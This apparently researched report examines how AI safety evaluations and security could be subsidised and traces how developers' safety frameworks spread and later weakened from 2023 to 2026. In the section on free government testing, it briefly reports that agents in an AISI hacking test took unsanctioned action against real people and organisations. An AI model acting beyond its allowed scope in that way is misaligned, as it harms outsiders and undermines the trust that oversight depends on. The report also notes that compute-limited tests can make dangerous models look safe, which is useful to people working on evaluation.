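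Funding for Let's Encrypt has no end date, but the service depends on its sponsors more than the other programmes depend on theirs. If it shut down, its certificates would start to expire within weeks, and millions of sites would have to find another supplier.

The three programmes don't show that subsidies need penalties to work. The registries got half their names signed without one, and both hospital records and web encryption grew quickly before their penalties began. Penalties seem to matter more for the holdouts. Electronic records and web encryption became nearly universal with penalties, while DNSSEC, which had none, stalled at between half and two-thirds in the countries that paid for it. Three cases are too few to be sure, especially as DNSSEC also offers the owner of a name less than encryption does. But a registrar with 500 names that has forgone €100 a year for a decade probably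 wouldn't sign them for a slightly larger discount.

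## Who could pay for evaluations and security at AI companies

Subsidies helped spread electronic hospital records and signed internet addresses, but the hospitals and registrars weren't racing one another for a large prize. AI developers are, and they can use extra money, chips or engineers to make their models more capable as well as safer. Paying for safety at one developer may therefore also change how its rivals behave.

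### When cheaper computing power makes AI less safe

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power (compute) and split it between performance and safety. A developer that spends *X_p* on performance and *X_s* on safety gets

*p* = *B* × (*X_p*)^*β*

*s* = *A* × (*X_s*)^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

Here *p* is performance and *s* is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so an *s* of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. *B* and *A* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, while *β* and *α* measure how quickly the results grow with compute. *θ* represents the safety tax. When *θ* is positive, a more capable model is harder to make safe.

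Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' total performance. If there are two developers and one has twice the other's performance, it has a two-thirds chance of winning. The winner gets a prize worth 1. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses *d*.

Suppose compute gets cheaper and a developer uses four times as much of it for each purpose. With *α* and *β* both at 0.5, performance doubles. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41%. If *θ* is 2, they halve, because the more capable model is so much harder to control. In general, using more compute for both purposes in the same proportion reduces safety if

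*θ* > *α*/*β*

Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition holds when identical developers choose their own split. More expensive compute then makes a disaster less likely if *θ* is above *α*/*β*, and more likely if it is below. They tested this and their other claims by solving the model for many sets of values, so the claims are well supported but not proven. Nobody has a good estimate of *θ* for frontier AI, so it is unclear whether cheaper compute for every developer would help.

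### A discount for one developer

A payer could also subsidize a single developer. The table shows the results of a race between two otherwise identical developers when *θ* is 2 and either developer can cause a disaster. The other values are *A* = 10, *B* = 1 and *d* = 1, with a normal compute price of 1. These values are illustrative, but they produce the pattern that Jensen and colleagues describe.

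| Discount for one developer | Its chance of winning if there is no disaster | Chance of a disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 7.4% |
| 50% off all compute | 57% | 7.8% |
| 90% off all compute | 69% | 7.9% |
| 99% off all compute | 81% | 6.6% |
| 99.9% off all compute | 88% | 5.0% |
| 50% off compute for safety only | 51% | 6.9% |

A moderate discount on compute makes a disaster more likely, mainly because the recipient spends much of the cheap compute on performance. A huge discount makes a disaster less likely because the race becomes so lopsided that neither developer gains much from further performance, and both put more of their effort into safety. When a developer's chance of winning is *q*, a 1% improvement in its performance raises that chance by about *q*(1 − *q*) percentage points, which is 0.25 points in an even race, 0.09 when one developer has a 90% chance, and 0.01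 when it has a 99% chance.

With these numbers, the discount doesn't help until it reaches somewhere between 90% and 99%. Few payers could afford that, and few governments would want to choose the winner of the AI race. The result also assumes that developers care about performance only because it helps them win. If the leader wants more capable AI for its own sake, it won't relax as much.

The last row of the table departs from the published model, in which compute costs the same whatever a developer uses it for. Even a small discount on safety work alone makes a disaster less likely immediately. But safety work is hard to separate from product development. For instance, engineers who work out how to get the best performance from a model in a dangerous-capability evaluation may also learn how to improve the product.

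### Which developer to help

Jensen and colleagues also compare possible recipients of a half-price discount when one developer gets twice as much performance from the same compute. The best choice depends on the safety tax. When the tax is moderately high, the discount should go to the more productive developer, because a wider lead relieves the pressure on it. When the tax is very high, nobody should receive the discount. When the tax is low and every developer can cause a disaster, helping the more productive developer is worse than helping its rival, because the rival would otherwise cut corners to keep up.

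Many funders would rather support the most cautious developer. Jensen and colleagues first define a cautious developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve. A discount for this developer is reliably better than one for its rival only if the rival thinks safety is much easier and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When the two developers' beliefs are closer, the discount may do more good at the rival.

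If a cautious developer is instead one that expects to lose more from a disaster, subsidizing the less cautious one is often better. A discount for the cautious developer puts pressure on its rival, which then neglects safety, and the cautious developer may be unable to make up for this. If the rival gets the discount, it is under less pressure to neglect safety, and the cautious developer still won't take many more risks to catch up.

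This advice seems to conflict with Zhuang and Bier's recommendation to give free security to the companies least likely to buy it, but the payer provides something different in each model. In Zhuang and Bier's model, companies receive protection that they can't use for anything else, and each protected company gives the others more reason to protect themselves. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers receive compute, which makes the recipient a stronger competitor.

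If adoption by one developer encourages the rest, a payer offering a service with no other use, such as an outside test or a security inspection, can reasonably start with the most reluctant developer. Cash or chips could also help the recipient compete, so a payer offering them has to consider the effect on the race first, and reluctance alone is a poor reason to choose a recipient.

### Rewards and sanctions

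Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, add rewards and penalties to their model of a race between careful and careless developers. A careful developer can slow down a careless rival, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it. It can also speed up a careful rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action slows down the developer that takes it.

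In a short race for a large prize, where careless developers move 1.5 times as fast as cautious ones, developers are better off if all are cautious once carelessness carries a 33% chance of ruin. Without sanctions, however, caution spreads by imitation only when that chance is above 78%. A sanction strong enough to halt a careless rival lets caution spread once the chance passes 33%, even if the sanction also halts the developer that imposes it.

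A reward must be efficient to have any effect. If it adds *g* to the recipient's speed and takes *k* from the giver's, caution spreads when the chance of ruin exceeds

1 − (1 + *g* − *k*)/(3 × 1.5)

The threshold is still 78% when *g* equals *k*, but it falls to 44% when *g* is 3 and *k* is 1.5. Even then, if a careful developer accepts help but gives none, it overtakes its helper and wins the whole prize. Developers that help others therefore remain rare, though they make caution more common. A government or charity is outside the race, so it could keep paying rewards without being overtaken.

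Strong sanctions can also slow developers down when the risk is so low that they would do better by being careless, while rewards don't have this effect. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high. But their calculation counts only the developers' payoffs, and a disaster in their model ruins only the careless developer. If a disaster could also start a pandemic, carelessness would be acceptable in far fewer cases, and excessive sanctions would be less of a danger.

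### Free testing by governments

Testing by government institutes is the clearest existing subsidy for evaluations. Taxpayers fund both the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, and neither has announced a fee for developers. This support is fairly close to the last row of the table, because it pays for safety work without giving the developer chips or cash.

The American institute, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and some tests can take place in classified settings. A private company couldn't easily buy a classified test, because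 the testers must be allowed to know how real weapons work.

The American institute's budget is small. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June, a House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew it.

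ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that its British counterpart, AISI, has roughly eight times as much funding, which implies about $80 million a year. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). In 2026, AISI also published tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

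Free testing still takes staff time, as any outside test does, and requires developers to trust AISI with a model that may have no safeguards. That trust is harder to give because AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened the security of its testing.

The tests are also getting more expensive to run. AISI found that agents solve harder tasks when they are allowed more compute, so a test with a low compute limit can make a dangerous model look safe. AISI has released a tool that saves compute by stopping a test once the estimate is precise enough.

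### Shared tools and grants

Some of this work can serve everyone at little extra cost, as free website certificates do. In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, a free toolkit for building and scoring evaluations. A companion collection offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations. According to AISI, the evaluation company Apollo Research abandoned its own system after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR built its testing platform on top of Inspect. In June 2026 AISI added a guide to the rest of its infrastructure, including how to contain a model during a test.

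These tools lower the cost of starting to test, but each new model still needs its own expert work, and anyone training a model can access the ready-made tests. Even the collection of tests needs outside money. Its maintainers' fundraising page on Manifund, *Inspect Evals*, lists the American institute as a user.

Grants pay for some of the more sensitive tests. The AI Safety Fund started in October 2023 with over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. In December 2025 it announced 11 grants totaling more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. SecureBio, for example, received money to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. An earlier grant supported its test of models' virology knowledge, as Frontier Model Forum's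 *Latest from the FMF* reported. The remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems.

A larger British-led fund, the Alignment Project, has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the fund's backers. But the fund pays for research on making AI behave as people intend, not for testing particular developers' models. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said in February 2026 that a second round was due, but the project's website says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

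Britain is also spending £100 million on a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it up to £200 million in credits for free use of their models. These credits cost the developers less than their face value, and a laboratory that relies on them has reason to stay on good terms with the companies that supply them.

Protecting model weights has attracted much less outside money. The same British budget gives £130 million to two cyber-defence programmes, but these cover infrastructure and businesses in general. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended standards for high-security data centers, mainly for military and intelligence use, but provided no money. RAND expected the strongest protection to need government help, which could take the form of a secure building that several developers rent.

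The landlord of such a building should charge the normal price for the chips inside it and subsidize only the security. Subsidizing the chips too would give tenants cheap compute, with the risks that Jensen and colleagues describe. The landlord would also have to keep the tenants' systems well separated, or one break-in could expose several developers' models.

### Whether developers lack money

The largest developers don't need grants to test their models, because testing costs little compared with what they already spend. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent audits, wants $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. That is about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, 100 evaluators would cost $46 million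 a year, or 0.15% of Anthropic's $30 billion computing deal with Microsoft.

Delaying a release for tests can cost a developer far more than paying the evaluators. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $200 million a month for the three months before rivals match it. Waiting a month for results then costs $200 million, over four times the yearly bill for those 100 evaluators. A payer could shorten the wait by keeping enough testers ready to work in parallel, or by testing early versions during development. But if rivals don't wait at all, subsidizing the tests still leaves the developer with most of the lost business, *L*.

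Hiring qualified staff also takes time, even with enough money. An evaluator of biological risks has to understand both pathogens and language models, and AI companies compete for the same people. The American institute has problems besides its budget. The House bill limits how many "critical technical experts" it may hire, and the institute lost two directors within months in 2026. A funder that only raises salaries may move evaluators from one organisation to another. Paying to train new ones would take longer but would increase the total number of evaluators.

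Lost capability is even harder to subsidize. No grant could restore the hacking ability that Moonshot cut from K3.1 Pro without also restoring the danger. Similarly, a grant could not give researchers back the time they lose under high security. A payer could in principle compensate a developer for lost sales, but the developer would have a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

Outside money therefore makes more difference to the evaluators than to the richest developers. The average AI Safety Fund grant in the latest round was about $455,000, which pays for roughly one person for a year at AVERI's rates. Smaller developers may also need help, especially those that publish their models' weights, since they can't recall a model if a later test finds a problem.

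### The evaluator's pay

Developers can easily afford outside tests, but an evaluator that depends on its client for income has a reason to be lenient. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $2 million a year, and a critical report lowers the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. The report then costs the evaluator an expected $600,000 in the first year alone. That loss can affect what the evaluator writes even if the developer never makes a threat. The conflict is becoming more pressing because six companies are due to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

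*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that auditors may fear losing access as well as future work. It recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the same client, and a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it has audited. An early standard for AI evaluations, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose any financial dependence. Disclosure helps readers discount a suspicious report, but an evaluator who depends on a company for money still has an incentive to favor it.

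AVERI avoids part of the problem by taking no cash from frontier developers, though it accepts free use of their models, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). The Decoder reported that it had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, some of it from employees of AI companies. Another donor, the insurance start-up behind the AIUC-1 standard, would benefit if more companies had audits. These donors don't all have the same interests, which is probably better than depending on one developer.

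Pooled funding separates an evaluator's pay more completely from the developer being evaluated. Developers pay into a common fund, and someone else chooses the evaluator and pays it a fixed fee whatever the result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money, allocating it and selecting qualified evaluators as separate problems.

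The best evidence for this arrangement comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants. Half the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then cut their emissions. The experiment also included surprise rechecks and, later, bonuses for accuracy, so we can't tell how much the pooled payment achieved alone.

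If six developers each paid $20 million a year, such a fund would have twelve times the American institute's budget. A compulsory fee would also give each developer less reason to skip a test, because the developer would owe the fee either way and skipping would spare it only the delay and its own staff's time.

The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project already pool developers' money, but the payments are voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the developers that contributed, now manages the AI Safety Fund. OpenAI gave about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and AISI oversees the choice of projects. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, OpenAI said that its gift would not influence that choice. But the people running a fund have some reason to avoid offending donors if they hope for another voluntary gift.

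Evaluators paid by a fund would still need access to the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) explains that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model uninvited risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Many thorough tests require more than sending a model questions. Pooled payment would work best if developers also agreed in advance to give the same access to every evaluator the fund chose, and gave up any right to reject one for its past findings.

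Public funding has its own conflicts of interest. ABC News reported that by November 2026 the American institute had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and that the government had asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could soften or withhold findings to please the industry. A fund with several payers and a duty to publish would make that harder, although some results, such as detailed instructions for an attack, would still have to stay secret.

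## How safety frameworks spread and weakened among AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Safety frameworks are the best-known case of a safety practice spreading from an early adopter to its rivals. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eighteen months later twelve companies had one. They adopted the frameworks without subsidies and with little pressure from customers. An international deadline probably did more than Anthropic's example to spread the practice. The companies that first promised to stop if safeguards fall short, the most expensive commitment in the frameworks, have since weakened that promise.

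### Twelve frameworks in eighteen months

| Date | Companies publishing a first framework | Months after Anthropic | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | 0 | 1 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | 3 | 2 |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 8 | 3 |
| June and July 2024 | Naver, Magic | 9–10 | 5 |
| February and March 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Nvidia, xAI | 17–18 | 12 |

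In May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) noted that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, and almost all of that growth came within a few weeks of the Paris summit.

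After that the count stopped rising, and METR still listed the same twelve companies in December 2025. Eight of the twenty signatories had published nothing that METR counted, including the French company Mistral and all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). In China, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set of safety commitments in December 2024, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework in July 2025.

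Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework. Companies that joined the list after that may only be obeying the law, so the twelve companies listed in 2025 are a better measure of voluntary adoption.

### Copying the leader or meeting a deadline

Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging others, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months. But in autumn 2023 the British government was also asking leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park, and OpenAI responded in October by announcing that it was writing one. Google DeepMind took eight months and published its framework in the week before the Seoul summit.

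The two companies also had access to the same advice. METR had introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, before any company had one, and its staff had already tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Former OpenAI employees had also founded Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI safety team, joined Anthropic in May 2024. OpenAI might therefore have written much the same document even if Anthropic had never published its own.

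For the nine companies that published after Seoul, the deadline explains the timing much better than imitation does. Seven of them published at about the time their promise fell due. If they were copying a rival, we would expect scattered dates, as each company noticed the practice and decided it was worthwhile. xAI released only a draft, said it would finish within three months, and missed that date. It published the final version in August 2025, about three weeks after saying it would sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

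Every company on METR's list had signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Moonshot also compete with Anthropic and could read its policy as easily as Meta could, but they had not signed and are not on the list. This comparison isn't conclusive, because a company that already wanted a framework would be more willing to sign, and a Chinese company has less reason to follow an American one. Still, if Anthropic's example had been enough by itself, at least one developer outside the Seoul group would probably have followed it.

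Anthropic, the early adopter, may have influenced what the commitments said more than it influenced the companies that signed them. The Seoul signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below them. Anthropic had published a working example of that structure eight months earlier. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. A practice can spread without tipping if the first adopter shows officials that it is feasible and they then ask other developers to adopt it.

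### What would tell the causes apart

Dated drafts would be the most useful evidence. If OpenAI's staff were already writing a framework before Anthropic published its own on 19 September 2023, Anthropic can at most have sped up their work. Interviews with the people who argued for a framework inside each company would show whether they persuaded their colleagues by citing a rival, a minister or a deadline.

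Shared details that no government asked for can also be evidence of imitation, because a common deadline doesn't explain why two companies make the same unusual choice. One example suggests that the influence ran in both directions. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, had a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Anthropic added a similar one in October 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). By December 2025, six of the twelve frameworks covered the automation of AI research in some form. Both companies may have reached the idea independently, but imitation would produce the same kind of match.

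Shared technical progress can also look like imitation. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger protections on new models within a few months of one another. Bengio and colleagues report that each had found it could no longer rule out that its model would help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic went first and says that some companies built filters like its own. But the three companies' models were about equally capable, so the companies would have reached their thresholds at around the same time even without watching one another.

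### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of these companies could triple their scores using only commitments that some competitor has already made. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices would have earned 75% and the median company got 20%. Appointing a senior risk officer is neither technically difficult nor expensive for a company of this size, yet only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and eight of the twelve didn't mention one. Even some of the less expensive practices evidently didn't spread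 from early adopters to their competitors.

The absolute scores deserve less weight. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that had also designed the ideal framework they were measuring against. Nuclear power has also had decades to develop its methods. And the researchers scored the companies' written policies, which may be better or worse than their practices.

By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks in December 2025 set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development, each one more than in March. But Stelling and colleagues found that most companies left important steps, including a pause, open with phrases such as "may consider", and often didn't make clear who had the final say.

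### Whether companies kept their 2023 pledges

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic's framework, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments included outside testing of models, protection of unreleased model weights, and research on risks to society. Researchers could check these commitments against the companies' behaviour.

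*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded the sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. Eleven companies scored zero in that area, so the other five averaged just over 50%.

A zero on weight security means that a company had published nothing to show that it protected its weights, not that it left them unprotected. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of the defences would help a thief, but a company could have an outside auditor confirm the main points without publishing the rest.

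An early adopter can see only its rivals' written promises, so the effect on it is much the same either way. Eleven of the twelve frameworks include a commitment to secure model weights, which makes it more common than almost any other commitment, but it is also the one companies have shown the least evidence of keeping.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, grades AI companies on safety twice a year. For its *2026 Summer AI Safety Index*, a panel of outside experts assessed nine companies in six areas. The institute hopes that making the companies' practices easy to compare will put pressure on them, much as crash-test ratings put pressure on carmakers.

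Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, or 2.66 points, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also led the previous edition, with the same range of grades, according to Fortune (2025). No company failed overall in that edition, though xAI and DeepSeek were already in the D range and Mistral wasn't included.

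The leaders' grades did not change, and the two lowest grades fell. The panel's standards may have changed between editions, so small changes in grades are unreliable. Changed standards are less likely to explain the wide gap between the first company and the last. That gap matters because some of the dangers depend on the least careful developer, and DeepSeek and xAI still did not have passing grades after nearly three years of Anthropic's example.

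Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved Meta up from sixth to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh. It also put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic on risk assessment, because OpenAI ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a wider range of outside testers. OpenAI's lead there is the best recent sign of competition over safety, but it concerns testing, which costs far less than a pause.

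### Outside testing and an exchange between rivals

Outside testing has spread more slowly than frameworks but has weakened less. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the American government's institute in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. Again, it is hard to tell how much the later signers were influenced by the first two and how much by the government, which was asking every developer for the same thing.

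In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse, such as planning attacks. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own models refused far fewer but got more wrong.

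The exchange made both companies' weaknesses public, which neither could easily have done by grading itself. Neither company gave up much by taking part. The models were already on sale, so no release was delayed, and the tests mostly examined how the models tend to behave rather than whether they could help start a pandemic. Each company gave access in return for access, so neither had to go first and hope the other would follow.

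But the testing depended entirely on goodwill. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the two matters were unrelated. Even so, a company can withdraw a rival's access when the rival's tests become inconvenient, just as it can over a commercial dispute.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

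Anthropic's first framework allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that it would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it promised to admit this publicly and press the US government for regulation.

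Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether the rest of the field adopted them. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce this publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

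Such a clause is sensible for a single company, because a developer that loses its customers to a careless rival protects nobody. But each company judges its own addition against the existing risk, which grows as other companies add to it. If six developers in turn each add 5% to the existing risk, the total rises by 34%, although each can truthfully call its own contribution small. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could collectively weaken standards in this way.

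The clauses also let a company relax its safety practices when a rival is careless but don't require it to tighten them when a rival becomes more careful. By contrast, players in the race experiments who copied their opponent's last move could copy caution as well as carelessness.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of its policy ended that promise. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it believes the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

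For some models, Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ widely from its own plans. If a model could help expert teams create weapons worse than any past pandemic, Anthropic recommends that every developer have security at roughly SL4, the level meant to stop standard operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections, known as ASL-3, to more kinds of use. The company had already narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the month it first applied it, by excluding sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the threats the standard covered. It argued that anyone seeking help with a weapon was more likely to trick the model into answering than to steal it.

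Anthropic replaced the general commitment with three promises about competitors. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The third, a promise to try to match a rival's better safeguard, is not limited to those models.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
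| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and no competitor is close | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with highly capable models can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

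Unlike OpenAI's clause, these promises can make Anthropic more careful, but the one that a single rival can trigger is the weakest. Anthropic has to match the field with a delay only if it has strong evidence about every competitor, so one secretive or careless developer is enough to release it from that promise. If six developers adopted this promise, each could wait for the other five. Similarly, in the short race described earlier, nobody wanted to be careful until everyone else was.

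### The case for the revision

Anthropic says three problems together made the old policy unworkable. The first is scientific uncertainty. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Such unclear evidence was unlikely to persuade competitors or governments to act alongside the company.

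The second is that governments turned towards competitiveness and growth, when Anthropic had expected them to respond as capabilities grew. The third is that the highest levels of protection may be impossible for one company to achieve alone, as RAND had said of SL5. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it says it rejected this because it would have defeated the purpose.

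Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made the competitive argument more bluntly, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead" (*TIME*, cited in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Google DeepMind's chief executive had recently expressed a similar view.

Anthropic also took on new obligations to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, obtain outside review of some of these reports, and commission a yearly check on whether it followed its own procedures. In June 2026 it said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, in a post quoted in MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). This position may be sincere even if the company can't safely pause alone.

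In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered nine criticisms from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the exchange. Amodei conceded some mistakes but listed decisions that had cost the company money, including using strong biological filters, delaying a model, supporting California's law and refusing the Defense Department's terms. He defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility and argued that a company influences its rivals far more when it is at the frontier.

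### The case against it

The old promise mattered only if keeping it would put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful rivals take the lead, "has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew the commitment before anyone could learn whether rivals would have followed. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers regard this as breaking a commitment, and that some now consider such promises from any developer worthless.

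Critics also doubt that Anthropic is only keeping up with its competitors. In November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the centre's announcement added that Anthropic was presenting self-improvement to investors as an advantage, had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and had lobbied to weaken safety bills.

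*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week, by the organisers' count. They included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, along with people who want AI built as fast as possible. Some signatories run or have founded other AI companies. The breadth of the group shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but its members disagree about what a safe company would do instead. Max Tegmark also signed, four months after the institute he leads had ranked Anthropic first. His signature is consistent with that ranking because the top grade was a C+.

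In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026), president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that anyone who justifies building a dangerous technology on the grounds that others would do it worse takes on a greater responsibility to change the circumstances that force the choice. He doesn't claim to know whether building it for that reason is wrong. By that standard, Anthropic's support for a collective pause counts in its favour only if the company works as hard for a pause as it does on its next model.

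An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had sought to show that it's possible "to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and said it remained true to its vision (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*).

Much of this dispute is about how rivals respond. Anthropic defends its place at the frontier by saying that competitors follow its example, but it explains why it won't promise to pause by saying that they would race ahead. Both can be true, because a rival gives up much less by publishing a policy or installing a filter than by stopping. If so, Anthropic's example can spread only the less demanding practices, and its presence at the frontier does little to bring about the more demanding ones. The critics have shown that the promise was worth less than it seemed, but not that a pause by one company would have made the world safer. In Gan's model, restraint by one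 lab out of three achieved about a quarter of what a common rule did.

### Whether a retreat spreads

By July 2026, reviewers for the AI Safety Index had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The four companies include the first three to publish a framework.

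OpenAI added its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic's decision in February 2026, so that decision cannot have prompted it. Anthropic's October 2024 clause is a more likely model, since it came before Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's clauses and rests on similar reasoning. But the companies also had other reasons to weaken their frameworks at the time. The US government turned against AI regulation in 2025, and models were approaching the thresholds at which the frameworks became expensive to follow.

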